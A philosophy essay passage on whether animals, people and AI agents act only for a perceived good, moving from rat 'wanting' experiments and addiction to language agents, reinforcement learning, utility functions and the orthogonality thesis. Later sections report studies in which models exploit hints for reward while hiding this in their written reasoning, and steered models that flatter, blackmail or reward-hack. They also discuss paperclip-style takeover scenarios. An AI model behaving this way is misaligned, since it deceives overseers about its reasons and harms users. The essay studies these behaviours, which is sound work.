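Critics of the guise of the good can say that the rats had no reason to expect anything good. They had learned only bad things about the lever, but they wanted it once their bodily state changed. The article's running head is "'Wanting' What You Know Is Bad", but salt was no longer bad for these rats, so what they "knew" was out of date. Over 80 percent of them also showed signs of liking in response to the lever, before they had tasted any more salt. These signs came near the end of each presentation, so liking may not explain why the rats approached so quickly. Still, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate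 "wanting" from liking.

The salt experiment does show that rats can want something that has never given them pleasure, when they need what it predicts. We would expect this if rats, like Aquinas's bird, perceive some things as useful. A Humean can reply that evolution simply disposed rats to approach signs of salt when they lack it. Both explanations predict what the rats did, so we can't use the experiment to decide between them.

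The role of dopamine is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region important in Berridge's theory, had no effect on salt appetite. This is a problem for his explanation of the result, but it doesn't change what the rats did when they saw the lever.

### Wanting what hurts

A better case against the thesis would involve something that stays bad. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala when rats encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. The rats repeatedly shocked themselves. The stimulation also made rats more defensive in a fear-learning task, so it wasn't simply a reward.

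Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found that stimulating only the neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, called D1, was enough to make rats shock themselves repeatedly. The stimulated rats received about 14 shocks a day, while control rats received fewer than two. When the researchers put a barrier in front of the shock rod, the stimulated rats climbed over it about ten times in twenty minutes and shocked themselves. On a day without stimulation, they touched the rod less than 15 percent as often as before.

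The results suggest that the stimulation made the *rod* attractive, and was not just a reward for touching it. About 60 percent of the rats worked for the stimulation when there was no rod, but some of the others went to the rod almost as often, even though they wouldn't work for the stimulation alone. There were only four of these rats in the D1 group and seven in a group whose neurons the researchers stimulated more generally.

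A defender can say that the rod looked good to the rats, and that this was an illusion, like the apparent bend in a stick in water. On this view, something appears good to an animal when the animal "wants" it, and that is all its appearing good consists in. "Wanting" normally leads animals to things that are good for them, such as salt when they need it, so it can misfire, as it does with the rod. This keeps the view from being trivial in the way that Hobbes's use of "good" was. But the fact that "wanting" can misfire doesn't show that it presents anything as good, since a heart can misfire too, and a heartbeat doesn't present anything as good.

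This defence also creates a problem for its supporters. If "wanting" something is enough for it to appear good, then the man who turns on radios may well see something good in turning them on. He would then fit the thesis, and defenders could no longer use him against the Humean theory. They can keep that argument if they say that an appearance of good must give the agent something she could count in favour of acting, but then they need some other reason to think that the rod looked good to the rats.

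### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge think the salt experiment helps explain addiction. If a bodily state can make even a repulsive cue attractive, changes in the same brain systems might make cues for pleasant drugs extremely attractive. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes these systems more sensitive in some people. On their theory, drug cues then trigger stronger "wanting", sometimes for years after the person stops taking the drug, while liking stays the same or declines. The salt-deprived rats are an imperfect model for this, because they liked the salt when they got it. The rats with the shock rod are closer to someone who "wants" a drug she no longer enjoys.

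Critics doubt that the theory applies to opioids. In one study, people with a heroin addiction felt euphoric after a dose of heroin, but brain scans found no increase in dopamine. This supports the claim that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure, but it is a problem for a theory that explains addiction by dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the participants had taken methadone only a day earlier, which could have hidden the effect. They add that such scans are insensitive, since dopamine may have to increase fivefold to change the measurement by 10 percent. Two studies of other opioids did find increases. Robinson and Berridge admit that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

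Whatever the mechanism is, Carruthers thinks that some people with addictions see nothing good in taking a drug but still take it intentionally. He denies that this is just habit, because a person who usually injects a drug may be satisfied with snorting it and may make elaborate plans to get it. His view is a serious challenge to the thesis about action.

Defenders can answer that she wants relief. Robinson and Berridge point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, but a craving can be unpleasant even without withdrawal. Carruthers himself says that such a person sees nothing good in the drug except release from the urge. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls Robinson and Berridge's theory useful but incomplete, and emphasises the frustration people face when seeking drugs. Ending this frustration might be another good they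 see. As with Jamie and the accident, we could test whether she wants relief by offering her a pill that ends the craving.

Robinson and Berridge also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for a placebo. They pressed the cocaine button more often, but insisted that both buttons gave a placebo and that they had pressed them equally often. This is good evidence of unconscious "wanting". It isn't a counterexample to the thesis about action, because the users pressed the buttons intentionally but didn't know they were choosing cocaine.

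Carruthers gives a more ordinary example. When he takes a break from writing to play solitaire, he often decides that a game will be his last and then starts another. He says he is bored, doesn't expect to enjoy playing or winning, and doesn't mind going back to work. He knows what he is doing, and he describes no unpleasant craving that another game would relieve. We have only his own report, and he may be overlooking some small pleasure. But if his description is right, he acts intentionally without seeing anything good in playing.

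*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats such separations as exceptions. On its account, wanting normally depends on a reward's value, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. This fits Kirwin's weaker view about exemplary actions, but someone who plays solitaire without seeing any good in it would still be a counterexample to the claim about *every* intentional action.

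## Whether artificial agents act for a good they perceive

A computer can also play solitaire for hours without seeing anything good in it. Most people would say that it doesn't want to play and isn't acting intentionally, so it is no more a counterexample to the guise of the good than a falling stone is. The question is harder for systems that pursue a goal over many steps, revise their plans when something goes wrong, and can explain why they acted. If such a system acts intentionally and sees no good in what it does, it is a counterexample. A follower of Aquinas will say there can be no such case, because an artefact has no ends of its own and can't perceive anything as good.

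### Borrowed ends

In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) says that natural things have ends of their own, while engineers impose ends on AI from outside. He calls AI's direction toward these imposed ends "teleonomy", a biologists' term for goal-directed behaviour controlled by a program. He grants that training might give a system new dispositions that look like rudimentary ends of its own. But he still considers the system's direction accidental, because these dispositions would depend on ends that engineers introduced, and because an AI system is a collection of parts rather than a single natural thing.

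Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a similar view from Aristotle. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but it is for sleeping on only because a carpenter made it for that purpose. Silicon likewise conducts electricity by its nature, but has no natural tendency to answer questions. Fourie adds that people impose ends on an AI system when they design, train and use it, and that these ends can conflict. For example, a company may train a chatbot to keep people talking, while a user just wants to book a train.

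Imposed ends can also explain behaviour that nobody asked for. Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity is that if there is to be a house, there must be bricks or something like them. Similarly, Fourie says, if a system has to achieve something over a long period and resources are scarce, it may have to acquire them, even though no designer made this a goal. If we said that such a system wants money, Fourie would accept this only as a description of how it functions.

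An end can come from outside a thing and still be the thing's own. Aquinas thinks that God gives natural things their direction, and people don't choose to want happiness. If an end from outside could never be a thing's own, no creature would have any ends of its own. Aquinas counts an end as a thing's own if the thing itself has an inclination toward it, as a stone has toward the ground but an arrow doesn't have toward its target. A trained system is more like the stone, because training changes the system itself, and the system keeps behaving in the new way after training ends.

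Tabaczek can reply that God creates a stone with its nature, while engineers only rearrange things that already have natures. This reply depends on Aristotle's view of what counts as a single thing. But even if we reject that view and say that a trained system has its own ends, this only shows that the system is like the stone, which perceives nothing. Tabaczek allows that AI could have an "appetite" in the broad sense of an inclination toward what suits it, possibly without knowledge of why.

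A will requires more, since it follows what an intellect presents as good. Tabaczek doubts that AI could grasp the first principles of action, such as the principle that good should be pursued, because this requires understanding what goodness is. His examples are voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. He also traces the human intellect and will to an immaterial soul that can't develop out of matter. For someone who doesn't believe in such a soul, his argument only raises a doubt about voice assistants, and many newer systems do much more.

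### What angels have and chatbots lack

An essay in Public Discourse (2024) argues that Aquinas can't be guilty of the prejudice of denying intellect and will to everything unlike ourselves, since he attributes both to angels, which have no bodies. In his view, an angel understands what a horse is without studying horses. Angels even resemble chatbots in some ways. Aquinas thought, for example, that angels don't really speak to people but only produce sounds like speech.

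The essay still denies that a language model has an intellect or a will. It argues that the model lacks an intellect because it only recombines what people have written and doesn't aim to grasp the world, so its output is no more language than an echo in a cave is the speech of rocks. The model lacks a will, on this view, because it has no purposes of its own that it could understand and put in order. The essay adds that there is no mind without a will, because even thinking about something is an activity with a purpose.

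The comparison with an echo is a good warning against treating fluent speech as proof of a mind. But an echo only returns what somebody shouted, whereas a language model can answer a question nobody has asked before. This doesn't prove that the model understands the question, but it means we need a better reason than the echo for thinking that it doesn't. The claim about purposes is plausible for a model that simply replies to messages, but less obvious for a program that keeps a goal in memory and uses a language model to work out how to reach it.

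*Why Technoscience Cannot Reproduce Human Desire According to Lacanian Thomism* (McAleer and Wojtulewicz, 2019) argues that human desire takes shape through a baby's dependence on its mother, and compares AI to angels because both are motherless. If this is right, no machine will have *human* desires. But Aquinas's angels also will what they see as good, so we can't conclude that a machine sees nothing as good because it lacks a mother.

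The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, begins from the belief that intelligence is part of how God created people in his image. LaPresse's *Holy See AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025) quotes the note's claim that AI can simulate some aspects of human reasoning but can't "replicate moral discernment". This is close to Tabaczek's doubt, but the guise of the good requires much less than moral discernment, since a burglar without it can still see something good in the silver he steals.

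Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) is more relevant to the ends that systems borrow from people. According to a summary in Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, the Pope holds that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. This fits Fourie's account of artefacts. Like a burglar's crowbar, a system can serve an end that its owners see as good without itself seeing anything good in that end.

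### Beliefs and desires in a language agent

The best case for saying that some machines have desires concerns language agents, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *AI Wellbeing*. A language agent is a program that stores observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to decide what to do next. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in Smallville, a simulated town. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal to the language model with a summary of the agent's important memories, and the model wrote plans. The agent then invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into the party.

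Whether the agent *wanted* a party depends on what a desire is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories, and most of them favour the agent:

| Theory of desire | What wanting a party requires | The Smallville agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Being disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if one's beliefs were true | Wants it |
| Interpretationist | Behaving in a way that makes sense if we attribute the desire | Wants it |
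| Representational | Having an inner representation of the party that plays the right causal role | Wants it, since the goal is a sentence in its memory |
| Hedonic | Being disposed to feel pleasure when the party seems to be happening | Doesn't want it, unless it can feel pleasure |

Many Humeans accept the dispositional theory, and none of the theories in the table defines desire in terms of seeing something as good. So if the agent wants a party in the sense given by one of these theories, this helps the critics of the guise of the good. The agent's desire consists of a stored sentence and a program that acts on it, and we can describe both completely without mentioning an apparent good.

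Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for a desire is a sentence of the form "You desire that P". Suppose we changed an agent's stored goal from "You desire that there be a party" to "A party would be good". If the agent went on behaving exactly as before, the word "good" would have no effect, and we couldn't claim to have given the agent an evaluation. The word would matter if the agent with the new sentence gave up the party on learning that everyone in town dreads parties, while the agent with the old one kept sending invitations. But the language model may well make both agents reconsider, since it has learned from the writings of people who reconsider such things. In that case, a defender of the guise of the good should look for an evaluation in how the model reasons, not in the words of the stored goal.

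Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Chris Heathwood's distinction between merely being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses the action by reasoning toward its basic goals, but not when it acts from compulsion or habit. On this view, the party-planner would be genuinely attracted to sending its invitations. But Quinn's radio man, whom they cite as an example of compulsion, can also reason toward his goal. They could reply that his basic goal arose abnormally, but it is hard to see why a goal that came with a written description should count as more normal than his.

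Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light has a few of these capacities to a low degree, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty. Today's AI agents have more of them. People still set most of their goals, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, but Chai and Railton don't think a system must set its own goals to be an agent.

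Chai and Railton list "affect and evaluation" separately from assigning expected values to actions, among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. Assigning these values may therefore not amount to seeing good in the actions, though it sounds similar. Railton's earlier dilemma about the good also applies. If a system's "values" are just whatever it pursues, then it pursues something valuable by definition, and the vacuum cleaner fits the guise of the good as well as a person does.

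### Reward and value estimates

Reinforcement learning lets us look at such numbers directly. In this kind of training, a system tries various actions and receives a number, the reward, which training teaches it to accumulate. Many such systems also learn a value estimate for each action, which predicts how much reward the action will lead to. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.9, the amount to predict is:

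*r*₀ + 0.9 *r*₁ + 0.9² *r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose a quick act brings a reward of 1 now, and a slow act brings nothing now but 2 one step later. The quick act is worth 1 and the slow act is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a system with accurate estimates chooses the slow act.

The system has to learn this. Suppose all its estimates start at 0 and, after each try, it moves the relevant estimate halfway toward what its latest experience suggests. If it tries both acts equally often, its estimates go like this:

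| Tries of each act | Quick act | Slow act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

The estimate for the slow act is lower in the early tries because the system must first learn what the next step is worth. If it chose by its estimates, it would still choose the quick act after two tries, but the slow one after three. With enough tries, the estimates approach 1 for the quick act and 1.8 for the slow one.

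The estimate of 1.8 may represent the slow act as good, or it may only rank that act above the quick one. The choice depends only on the ranking. If we subtracted 3 from both estimates, they would be −1.2 and −2, and the system would still choose the slow act. Its choice therefore doesn't show whether it is picking the better of two goods or the lesser of two evils. A patient choosing between two treatments can tell us that she likes neither, but the system can't make that distinction from these two numbers.

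Besides ranking acts, the estimate represents an amount of discounted reward, and it can be right or wrong about that amount. If we subtracted 3 from it, it would be a false prediction, and further training would push it back toward 1.8. This still falls short of representing the act as good, just as a bookmaker can predict how many goals a team will score without seeing anything good in goals.

A defender may reply that the system picks whichever act has the highest estimated reward, whereas the bookmaker doesn't try to increase the number of goals. The system's prediction therefore guides its choice, somewhat as seeing a point in an action guides ours. On the attitude version, that may be all it takes for an act to appear good. A Humean will say that this guidance shows only what moves the system. To establish more than that, the defender needs to show that the system could be mistaken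 about what is worth doing, not just about how much reward it will get.

### Three ways to go wrong

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that helps to separate the possible mistakes. An algorithm recommends comedy, drama or addictive content. Each user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches her taste or is addictive. The algorithm gets a reward of 1 when she watches and 0 when she doesn't. It can therefore earn the maximum reward either by giving users what they like or by giving everyone addictive content.

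The algorithm's estimate of the reward may be wrong. For example, it might predict that comedy fans will watch drama when they won't. More experience will normally correct such errors.

The reward may not fit the designer's purpose. Suppose the designer wanted people to enjoy their evenings and used watching as a stand-in for enjoyment. If the algorithm gives everyone addictive content, it correctly predicts its reward and receives all of it, but the designer doesn't get what she wanted. Fourie reports that Pan and colleagues distinguished three forms of this problem. The reward may include the right things but weigh them wrongly, use a different property in place of the intended one, or measure the right property over too narrow a range.

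The designer's purpose may itself be bad. If she only wanted to keep people watching to sell advertisements, addictive content serves that purpose, and her users are worse off even though the estimate, the reward and the purpose all match.

A false estimate is like picking up the wrong bottle in Orsi's example. The algorithm can't make the other mistake in that example, about whether the antibiotic was worth taking, because it doesn't treat reward as a guess about what is worth having. Reward works for the algorithm much as the word "good" does for Hobbes.

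The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, a comment on *Magnifica humanitas*, makes a similar point using Plato's *Euthyphro*. In that dialogue, Socrates asks, in effect, whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. The comment argues that the puzzle disappears if we substitute AI for God, because nothing would become good just because an AI chose it, and we can easily imagine an AI choosing something bad. This shows that we can ask whether an AI's choice was good, but not that the AI has any view about it.

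A defender might compare the recommendation algorithm with Aquinas's dog, which goes after food without being able to question whether it is good. But the dog can be wrong about its own good, as when it eats chocolate, which can poison it. It is much harder to say what would be bad for the algorithm. If we call it a bad algorithm because it fails to do what its owners want, we are judging it by their ends, as we judge a blunt knife by its user's.

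It can also be hard to tell what a trained system is pursuing. Some training methods adjust a system's tendencies without giving it any value estimates, and a system may not pursue even a well-designed reward. Fourie describes cases in which a system competently pursues something else. For example, if a game always puts a coin at the right-hand end during training, the system may learn to go right, and keep going right when the coin is somewhere else.

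Ward and colleagues propose a way to identify what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire destroys his neighbour's car. He would still burn down the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

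By this test, the recommender intends people to watch. A policy of showing everyone comedy would normally earn only 0.5 on average, because half the users prefer drama. If we guaranteed that everyone would watch anyway, the same policy would earn 1, and the algorithm would have no reason to match anyone's taste. The test resembles the one we considered for Jamie and the accident.

The test lets us answer Anscombe's question "Why?" by saying that the algorithm recommends drama to get people to watch, but we can still ask why it aims at that. In the definition, "good for the agent" means only that the agent's utility is high, so the test shows us the algorithm's end but not whether it sees any good in that end. Even when it gives people what they like, it isn't doing so for their sake. If they stopped watching what they like and watched only addictive content, it would show them that instead.

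### Why a utility function proves little

Researchers often describe an AI system by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. It can sound as though a system with a utility function must have an opinion about what is good. But we can fit a utility function to anything that chooses consistently. Suppose a chooser can compare any two options and never goes round in a circle, preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. For a finite list of options, we can then define:

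*u*(*x*) = the number of options on the list that the chooser ranks no higher than *x*

Let *u*(*x*) be the number of options that rank no higher than *x*, including *x* itself. If a chooser prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, tea gets 3, coffee 2 and water 1. Whenever *x* ranks above *y*, *u*(*x*) is greater than *u*(*y*), because every option counted for *y* is also counted for *x*, and *x* itself is counted only for *x*. So the chooser always acts as if it were maximising *u*. This also applies to the man who turns on radios, since we can assign 2 to a radio that is on and 1 to a radio that is off. A defender of the guise of the good and a Humean can both accept these numbers and still disagree about whether he sees anything good in turning radios on.

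Choices between gambles give us more informative numbers. Suppose the chooser is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of tea and a 30 percent chance of water. If we set tea at 1 and water at 0, coffee gets 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles meet some further conditions of consistency, numbers like these can represent all those choices. But we chose the 0 and the 1 ourselves, much as we choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The 0.7 represents how the chooser ranks coffee against certain gambles, not what, if anything, it likes about coffee.

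An agent can choose inconsistently and still see good in what it chooses. Someone may pick tea over coffee for its taste, coffee over water for its warmth, and water over tea because it is healthier, as she keeps changing her mind about what matters. No utility function fits her choices, but she sees something good in every drink she picks. Chai and Railton point out that behaviour usually leaves a system's beliefs and preferences greatly underdetermined, and that this is equally true when we infer other people's. So choices alone can't settle whether an agent sees good in what it chooses, and we also need evidence about what produces those choices.

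### Experiments on preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They put each pair in both orders and asked repeatedly, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ, so that:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

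Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by about 1.4, the model chooses *x* about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. The chance of finding a cycle in their preferences fell below 1 percent for the largest ones. When the researchers asked questions without listing any options, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that lives in some countries were worth much more than lives in others.

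These results are good evidence that the models' choices weren't just noise. But a model can choose consistently without having a view about what is good, and GPT-4o need not have regarded anything about the favoured lives as better. The models also had to pick one of two options, so even a model with no view had to produce a choice. A more useful finding for our question is that the researchers could predict the utilities from patterns of activity inside the larger models. This suggests that something in that activity represents how a model will rank an outcome, though it might instead represent something that is merely correlated with the ranking.

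Researchers have also compared what language models say they prefer with what they choose, with mixed results. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles that models endorsed with their choices in concrete situations. Minor changes in how a situation was presented often reversed the model's choice. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked models which topics they preferred, then watched what the models chose while moving around a virtual environment, sometimes at a cost. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others.

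We would expect a model's statements to agree with its choices if it valued something, but also if training had simply made both fit the same character. The correlation is therefore some evidence that its choices aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show whether the model chooses a topic because it sees something good in it.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Language models can answer the question "Why?" about their actions, and many write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes that helping someone would be worthwhile and then helps, it seems to have acted for an apparent good. Whether it did depends on whether the reason it wrote down led it to help.

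Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint very probably made the difference. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent of the time. They also trained a model in six environments where it could get a high reward by exploiting a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this on more than 99 percent of the questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

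These models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates. The kind of failure matters more here than the rate, because people fail this way too, like the cocaine users in the button-pressing experiment. A model's written reasons may justify its answer without explaining why it gave that answer. So when a model's written reasons include that an action is good, we can't yet conclude that it acted because the action seemed good to it.

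A better test is to change something inside the model and see what happens. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified and altered internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This changed the model's preferences and how often it flattered users, resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, or gained reward in ways its designers hadn't intended. So these representations help to cause the behaviour, unlike reasons that a model makes up afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

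Zare asks whether such a state represents anything the way a belief does. She uses four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models: the state should usually be accurate, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. There is good evidence that models use their emotion representations, and partial evidence that these are coherent. But accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, because no plain fact makes fear or gratitude correct in the way that rain makes the belief that it is raining correct. Zare thinks the nearest counterpart is appropriateness, meaning whether the emotion fits the situation.

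Tenenbaum's version of the guise of the good needs a standard like this for intentions. For people, a defender can appeal to practical reason or to a human being's own good. Zare thinks a model would need a character for its emotions to count as appropriate or inappropriate in the full sense. To have a character, it would need a body or something similar to regulate, so that things could go well or badly for it. It would also need a lasting history and a self-model that ties that history to stable values. If she is right, current models can have states that work rather like emotions without having a standard of their own by which those states could be mistaken.

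### How the thesis applies to machines

On the content version, the belief that an action is good must help explain the action, and Sofroniew's method suggests how to test this. Researchers could look for a representation of goodness in a model that regularly chooses to give money to charity, weaken it without changing the description of the options, and see whether the model still gives. If it does, the belief wasn't why it gave. If it stops, researchers should still check whether the representation was of goodness or only of what people approve of, since a model trained on human writing could easily track approval. Cases in which most people approve of something harmful would help distinguish the two.

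The attitude version is harder to test, because experiments can show at most whether a model has intentions, and the rest follows from the thesis. But then we need a standard by which those intentions could be wrong. The designer's purpose would provide one, but it would be the designer's standard and not the model's. Better evidence that the model has its own standard would be that it gives up a goal because it concludes the goal isn't worth pursuing, and not because it can't reach it or would earn less reward. Someone who thinks about what to do can treat her own ends as open to correction in this way, but the recommendation algorithm can't. The experiments on stated reasons show that we would also need to check whether the conclusion changed what the model did.

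Tabaczek and the essay on angels could say that even this would only imitate practical reasoning. A Humean could accept that the model has desires and say that one had simply overcome another.

Artificial agents are also possible counterexamples to the thesis. The Smallville agent works toward its party over a whole day and adjusts its plans to what people tell it, and a Humean can say that it acts intentionally without seeing any good in what it does. A defender can reply, as she did about toddlers, that the thesis covers only rational agents and that this agent isn't one. She may say that it doesn't understand the words in its memory, or that nobody can act for reasons without being conscious. These are serious objections, and they don't depend on the guise of the good. But if her only reason for denying that the agent acts intentionally is that it sees no good in the party, she has assumed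 the thesis that the example was supposed to test.

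## Whether the thesis limits the goals of an intelligent machine

If a machine can act for a good that it perceives, a very intelligent one might still not perceive the right goods. Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't count on such a machine to see that human lives matter and leave us alone. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal".

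Nick Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip machine became the standard example. It is not hostile to people, but they use land and energy that it could use to make paperclips, and it could also use their atoms.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with a man Derek Parfit invented, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner even if he is irrational.

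The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system may also need some intelligence before anything in it counts as a goal. A mind that could alter itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

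Both versions concern what is possible. Bostrom adds that giving a machine a particular goal may be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for inferring from "such minds are possible" that "we should expect almost no connection between intelligence and motivation", a claim that is much harder to defend.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supports the thesis by imagining an alien who offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, which shows that intelligence can be used to make paperclips as well as to pursue any other goal. But we would make them for the money, so the example doesn't show that an intelligent agent could want paperclips for their own sake. Armstrong comes closer to showing this by imagining a society that spends a million years and huge resources trying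 to build an efficient machine with some chosen final goal. To deny that such a machine is possible, we would have to say that the society must fail. A follower of Aquinas might say this, arguing that the society could only build a tool without a will.

Bostrom also finds support in Hume. If a belief can't move anyone without a desire, then no discovery can give a machine a new goal by itself. But he thinks his thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong, for any of these reasons:

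- The machine might have standing desires that are strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
- It might become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that would move it.
- It might be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

He similarly says that a superb planner might lack the faculty for understanding objective moral facts, even if anyone who fully understood them would act on them.

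### Seeing paperclips as good

The guise of the good is consistent with all of this. A machine determined to make paperclips could see paperclips as good. It would be acting for an apparent good, like Raz's racist, who is wrong about what is worth having. The thesis requires agents to see good in what they pursue, but it doesn't by itself limit what they can see as good.

The thesis may still affect what could make the machine stop. On the content version, the machine makes paperclips partly because it believes there is something good about them. If it came to believe that there was nothing good about them, it could no longer make them intentionally. A Humean would say that it could lose the belief and keep making them intentionally. So if the content version is true and intelligence corrects beliefs about what is good, intelligence can cause a machine to lose some of its goals.

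This would rarely be enough to protect us. The machine would have to find *nothing* good in more paperclips, and paperclips are useful for holding paper together. Since people can do what they judge to be worse, the machine might also agree that human lives matter far more and make paperclips anyway. On the attitude version, paperclips might still appear good to it after it had concluded that they weren't. And losing a bad goal wouldn't give the machine a good one unless agents also wanted whatever they saw as good.

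A real conflict with the orthogonality thesis therefore requires further premises:

1. There are truths about what is good that don't depend on what anyone happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent discovers them.
3. Discovering them moves the agent to act on them, or corrects its final goals.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if it holds, we might not be safe. Häggström recalls a possibility Bostrom raises in his later book *Superintelligence*, that if pleasure is the only good, a machine that acted on the moral truth might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

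Philosophers disagree about these premises. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that judging that you ought to do something necessarily motivates you to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

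*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends the premise about discovery. It argues that a machine capable of taking over the world would know calculus and would know that there can't be married bachelors, so it could work out moral truths too. But a machine has a reason to correct its mistakes in calculus, because they would make it build bad factories, whereas a mistake about the value of paperclips wouldn't reduce the number it makes. The essay is more convincing when it argues that imagining a brilliant paperclip-maker doesn't prove that one is possible, since we can also imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution.

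### A superior intellect that chose badly

Gonçalo Costa, in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, takes all three premises from Aquinas. He asks why the supremely intelligent machines in films like *The Terminator* decide to exterminate us, and he blames voluntarism, the view that we want what we want and use reason to get it. For Aquinas, the intellect judges what is good and the will follows, unless passion interferes. Costa thinks that reason can grasp moral truths as well as mathematical ones, and that a healthy person can just see that exterminating humanity is evil. He concludes that a mind superior to ours would see this more clearly, and so would never exterminate us.

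Costa doesn't believe that a machine could have such a mind, because he thinks matter can't acquire an intellectual soul. This makes his argument less reassuring than it sounds, since Bostrom's machine only needs to be good at planning, which Costa refuses to call intelligence. Costa could agree that a machine without an intellect might turn us all into paperclips. He also suggests that anyone who disagrees with him must call Hitler's conclusions rational. But Bostrom can reply that a person may competently plan something monstrous that nobody has good reason to do.

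A machine with a superior intellect might still choose badly. In Aquinas's account, the devil had such an intellect and no passions to mislead him, but he sinned by wanting something good and ignoring a rule.

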